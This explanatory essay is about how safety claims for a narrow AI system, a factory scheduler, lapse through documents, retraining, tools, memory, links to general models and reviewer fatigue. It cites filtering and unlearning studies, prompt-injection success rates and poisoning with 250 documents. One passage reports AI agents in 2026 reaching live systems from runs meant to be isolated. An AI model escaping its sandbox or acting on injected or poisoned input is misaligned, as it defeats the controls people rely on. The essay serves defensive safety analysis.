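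Filtering did little harm to general performance. The strong filter lowered the average score by half a point, and the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 44.9 to 43.2 per cent. The weak filter raised the average by almost two points, but nearly all of that gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

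The team then took 1,000 abstracts of papers on the withheld subject and had a language model write a question about each that an expert could answer from memory but a layperson would need the abstract to answer. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt because they could read it, even though they had not learned the subject.

The team could largely block this with circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the supplied text contained the answer. But all of the defences failed when the team both supplied documents and trained the models further on the subject.

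*Deep Ignorance* responds to the problem of supplied documents by noting that anyone who can find the right document can also read it without a model. This is a fair point about misuse by people, but it is less reassuring about what the system itself will do, because a system that reads a staff directory may then act on it. The paper also points out that a company could use the effect to its advantage by releasing a model without the dangerous knowledge and giving trusted users a library for it to consult.

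Documents can also carry instructions. Bengio, Clare and their colleagues discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input designed to get round a model's safeguards. By developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers who get ten tries succeed about half the time, as Bengio and colleagues report. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5

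and p would be about 0.067, or one in fifteen. Real tries are not independent, but a factory model that reads every supplier's e-mail gives outsiders many of them.

The gearbox scheduler trained only on logs is much safer here than a filtered language model, because it cannot read and so could learn nothing from an essay on blackmail. This protection ends if somebody adds a component that can read, and the owners then have to control which documents reach the system. Shumailov and colleagues recommend screening a model's inputs and outputs, but expect any screen to be imperfect, because whether a text is harmful can depend on its context.

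### Further training

A model keeps knowledge supplied in a prompt only as long as the prompt is present, but further training stores knowledge in the weights. How much training this takes depends heavily on whether the model ever had the knowledge. Developers can try to make a finished model unlearn a subject, but unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge more than they remove it. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

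Filtering held up far longer in *Deep Ignorance*. The team trained its models on research papers about the withheld subject for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, in two passes through the collection. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected by circuit breaking alone. They also still lacked the withheld knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking. The Wikipedia result may matter more to a firm that adapts a model to its own documents, since nobody there is trying to restore the missing knowledge.

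In a statement from the University of Oxford, Casper said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." The team is more cautious in the paper, writing that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get than the extra steps. The collection they used, together with others like it and the matching tests, had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

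In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) examined the released models and concluded that missing information alone may not explain the resistance the team had measured. Leaving a subject out of the training data therefore does not prove that a model will be slow to learn it.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn to fill in gaps in sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and barely changed performance on other proteins.

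Fine-tuning on the removed proteins almost completely restored the lost performance. Fine-tuning even the largest model cost only $47 to $79 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the long training runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They say that recovering the lost performance there took 10,000 steps, but *Deep Ignorance* gives that number as the length of the test and does not report full recovery.

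The protein result is the clearest evidence that filtering can be easy to undo. But it comes from an easy case, because viral protein sequences are public and already in the form the model needs. The researchers also measured how well models predicted proteins, not whether they could cause harm. They found that models didn't readily learn about a missing viral family from data on other families, which makes controlling access to data a promising safeguard where the data aren't already public.

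Developers can make the missing subject harder to learn by pushing against it during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data and used some of them in reverse. In simplified form, the two kinds of training step are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇K(θ)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇R(θ)

θ is the model's weights, K its error on the text it keeps, and R its error on the removed medical text. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which an error grows fastest, η is the size of a step, and c makes the suppression steps larger. An ordinary step goes downhill, so the model gets better at the text it keeps. A suppression step goes uphill and makes the model worse at medicine. The experimenters took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones.

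They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, less than one book of 100,000 words. With suppression, it needed 2.09 million, or about 16 books. That is 20 times as much, but only about 0.01 per cent of the text in its pretraining. Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model. Suppression hardly affected performance on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology.

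Filtering alone lasted for 0.10 million tokens of further training in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, but still protected models after 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes, filters and tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts journal text, which may improve partly because the model picks up the style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions. A claim that a model "resists" further training should therefore specify the test used.

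Another idea was to teach a model falsehoods about the withheld subject, so that later training would have to overcome them. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with research papers rewritten to include false information and found no convincing benefit. Fine-tuning on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the papers taught the models what writing on the subject sounds like.

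The most dependable protection is to control who can train the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The gearbox factory can keep its scheduler's weights on one computer, require two people to approve any update, and repeat the original tests after each update.

### New tools and network links

Giving a model a tool mainly removes the limit on what it can affect. The link to the suppliers' ordering pages, for example, does this without any retraining. Some tools, such as search engines, also remove the limit on what the model knows. A search engine reopens the first route because it brings in documents that no one has chosen for the model to read.

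Mateusz therefore distinguishes the capabilities of a model from those of the joint system it belongs to. Software that lets a model plan and act over many steps can expand what the joint system can do, while a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can reduce it. Because the effects depend on the whole system, a test of the model alone can be accurate and still become irrelevant. Controls added after training work only if the model is not skilled enough to get around them.

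In 2026, AI agents reached live systems from training and test runs that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes one case. Anadolu Agency reported others that Anthropic had disclosed in July, and the Press Trust of India reported a training-run case in September.

These agents were general models with strong computing skills, so the cases are weak evidence of what a scheduler trained on furnace logs would do with an unintended network connection. They are still a reason not to rely on a network diagram, because the testers believed their barriers had no gaps, and a factory's engineers could make the same mistake.

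How much a new link weakens the limit depends on what can pass through it. Suppose the ordering page accepts only a choice of 8 suppliers, 12 grades of steel and 20 quantities. The scheduler can then send

8 × 12 × 20 = 1,920

different orders, and an inspector could list them all. If the page also has a box for 200 characters of free text, using only lower-case letters and spaces, the number of possible messages is 27²⁰⁰, which has 287 digits. Nobody can check those in advance. The fixed form still lets the scheduler waste money, so the owners need a spending limit, and they have to enforce it in software that the scheduler cannot change.

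Mateusz suggests a similar arrangement for an AI assistant built into a computer's operating system. It could tidy folders with little supervision but would face more checks as the work became riskier, and its internet access would be limited and easy to oversee. But tidying folders and getting around a security measure both take some skill with computers, so the checks have to cover any abilities the developers could not leave out.

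### Memory and continued learning on site

A system can also acquire new knowledge as it works. It may keep notes and reread them later, in which case the notes act like a prompt that no person wrote, or it may update its weights from each day's results. Either way, the limit on its knowledge weakens gradually, without an engineer approving any particular change.

Suppose the real shift leader rejects schedules at the same rates as the simulated one, 30 per cent of those with long idle gaps and 5 per cent of the rest. The scheduler produces three of each kind a day. In one day it can expect 0.9 rejections of schedules with long gaps and 0.15 of the others, so it can learn almost nothing about her. After 100 days the expected totals are 90 and 15, with standard deviations of only about 8 and 4. If the system keeps its records, it can use them to predict her decisions. If the engineers restart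 it each night from a saved checkpoint, as Drexler proposed, it starts each day with no record of her earlier decisions.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether permitted data can restore withheld knowledge. The Wikipedia articles in *Deep Ignorance* restored nothing, but Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 would be perfect. That closed 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a second set of tests, the training closed 33 per cent of the gap.

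The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filtered model still lacked something. The most likely reason the results differ is how close the new data are to the withheld subject. Wikipedia articles teach very little about hazardous biology, while a mutation in a human protein has a lot in common with one in a virus. In the factory, another year of furnace temperatures should not weaken a claim that the system is ignorant of people, but a year of rejected schedules is much closer to that subject.

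Continued learning also lets outsiders influence the system. According to Bengio and colleagues, as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model respond to particular prompts in ways its developers did not want. If a factory's AI system learns from suppliers' paperwork, those suppliers play a small part in its training.

Restarting the scheduler every night keeps the limit in place but also prevents it from retaining what it learns about worn cutters. The engineers could instead collect the records, delete the columns about people, and retrain the scheduler once a quarter on the remaining data. They would also have to test the retrained scheduler before using it, because it could still learn something about the shift leader from rejected schedules, even after they delete her name.

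### Connection to a general model

Connecting a narrow system to a general model can remove both limits at once, without changing the weights of either. The combined system has the general model's knowledge of people, law and computers, along with the narrow system's control of the furnaces.

The evidence here is indirect. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a filtered language model can use information it never learned in training, and a general model could supply it as easily as a person could. Mateusz's point about joint systems also applies, since a control strong enough for the scheduler may be too weak for the general model beside it. None of this measures how dangerous a particular pairing would be.

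How much later access weakens the limits depends largely on which way information flows. In the mildest arrangement, the general model receives a copy of the schedule and explains it to staff, but nothing it writes can reach the scheduler. If it also turns staff requests, such as "finish batch 14 by noon", into settings for the scheduler, it affects the furnaces through those settings. If it decides what to ask for and uses the scheduler as a tool, the owners have in effect put a general system in charge of the line. The scheduler's ignorance of people then no longer protects anyone, because the general model makes the plans and does know about people.

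The owners can keep a connection one-way by using hardware that passes data in only one direction. If they need requests to flow back, they can restrict them to a short list of settings with fixed ranges, like the ordering form. Similarly, in Drexler's engineering team of specialists, the specialist that talks to the customer passes on only a formal specification. The specification protects the separation better when it is harder to use for anything beyond its purpose.

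The general model's knowledge can also reach the scheduler more slowly, if engineers use its answers as training examples. This is further training, so they should test the scheduler afterward as they would after any other update.

### People who act on the output

As people come to trust a system, the limit on what it can affect can also weaken, even if no engineer gives it new access. A shift leader who checks every schedule the system writes in January may approve them unread by summer, after six months without a bad one.

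The reviewer has 120 recommendations to check in an eight-hour shift, which gives her four minutes for each. If the owners add three more production lines of the same size and she still reviews everything, she has one minute for each. The system's formal permissions haven't changed, but far more of its output now reaches the machines without proper checking.

Mateusz's example of an AI surgeon shows how to give a reviewer something more useful than an approve button. The system first tests its plan on a digital model of the patient. Before any movement, the operator sees a simulation of it and its possible results, perhaps with probabilities. The system hands over to a human surgeon when the uncertainty and the stakes are high.

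A second check helps most when it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Bengio and colleagues call this approach defence-in-depth, in which one layer may stop a harm that another has missed. If two reviewers each miss 5 per cent of dangerous schedules and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same schedule 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If both rely on the same persuasive explanation from the system, they may miss the same schedules, and the combined miss rate could stay near 5 per cent. The factory would do better with one reviewer and a separate program that checks temperatures and spindle speeds without reading the explanation.

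The table sets the six routes side by side.

| Route | Limit it removes | Evidence | What would keep the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the prompt | Knowledge, while the text is present | Direct: filtered models answered questions when given the abstract | Control over which documents reach the model; no ability to read, where the job allows it |
| Further training | Knowledge, lastingly | Direct but mixed: long resistance in *Deep Ignorance*, cheap recovery in protein models | Control of weights and data; new tests after every update |
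| Tools and network links | Action, and knowledge if the tool can search | Direct for general models: the isolation failures of 2026 | Fixed forms, and spending and access limits outside the system's control |
| Memory and learning on site | Knowledge, gradually | Mixed: no effect from Wikipedia, partial recovery from related protein data | Restarts from a checkpoint; screened records and scheduled retraining |
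| Connection to a general model | Both | Indirect: inferred from supplied documents and from how joint systems work | One-way data flow; a short list of permitted settings |
| People who act on the output | Action | Mostly reasoning | Time to review; an independent check before anything runs |

### The gearbox factory's year

In January, the owners of the gearbox factory have a scheduler that was trained from scratch on logs and a simulator. An inspector has accepted the three claims in its safety case: it cannot break into a supplier's computer, even with open internet access; its outputs reach only the machine controllers and a screen that can show only fixed messages; and it has no information about any individual employee.

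In March the purchasing department connects the scheduler to its suppliers. The claim about access stops being true when the link goes live, because an output can now send a lorry across the country. The claims about capability and knowledge still hold. The capability claim already accounted for internet access, and a network trained only on furnace data has not learned how to attack a computer. With the fixed form, which allows 1,920 possible orders, and a weekly spending limit, the owners can write a new access claim that an inspector could check almost as thoroughly as the old one.

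The link also brings staff data into the database that holds the furnace logs, though nobody in purchasing intended this. Each delivery produces a receipt with the staff number of whoever signed for it, and the receipt is stored there. In June the engineers retrain the scheduler on the spring's records. Deliveries signed for by number 17 tend to reach the line an hour late, and the scheduler learns to plan around this. The claim about knowledge no longer holds, because the scheduler has learned something about an individual employee. A search of the data for names, which supported the claim in January, would still find none.

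In September the owners add a language interface so that the shift leader can type questions such as "Why is furnace 3 idle?" They use a general model, connected in both directions because she also wants to move batches by asking. The general model can write programs, and it may well pass practice break-ins that the scheduler failed. The claim about capability no longer holds for the combined system unless testers can show that it fails them too. The interface also replaces the fixed messages with free text, and staff soon mention their colleagues' illnesses and holidays in it.

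| Month | Change | Original claim that lapses | What the owners could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Supplier-ordering link | Access: outputs stay inside the plant | Claim only that orders pass through a fixed form, up to a weekly limit |
| June | Retraining on records from the link | Knowledge: nothing about any employee | Delete staff numbers, return to the January weights and retrain |
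| September | Language interface with a general model | Capability: unable to break into a supplier's computer | Let the general model read a copy of the schedule but send nothing back |

The shift leader could have got most of what she wanted without a general model. A program with 30 sentence templates can report that furnace 3 is idle because batch 14 is late, and she could move a batch from a menu. The capability claim would then still hold, although the conversation would be less natural.

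When the inspector returns in December, the owners will still be able to reverse most of these changes. If they unplug the general model, close the ordering link and reload the January weights, the three claims will again be true of the software. They will also need someone to order the steel, because the clerk who used to do it left in May.
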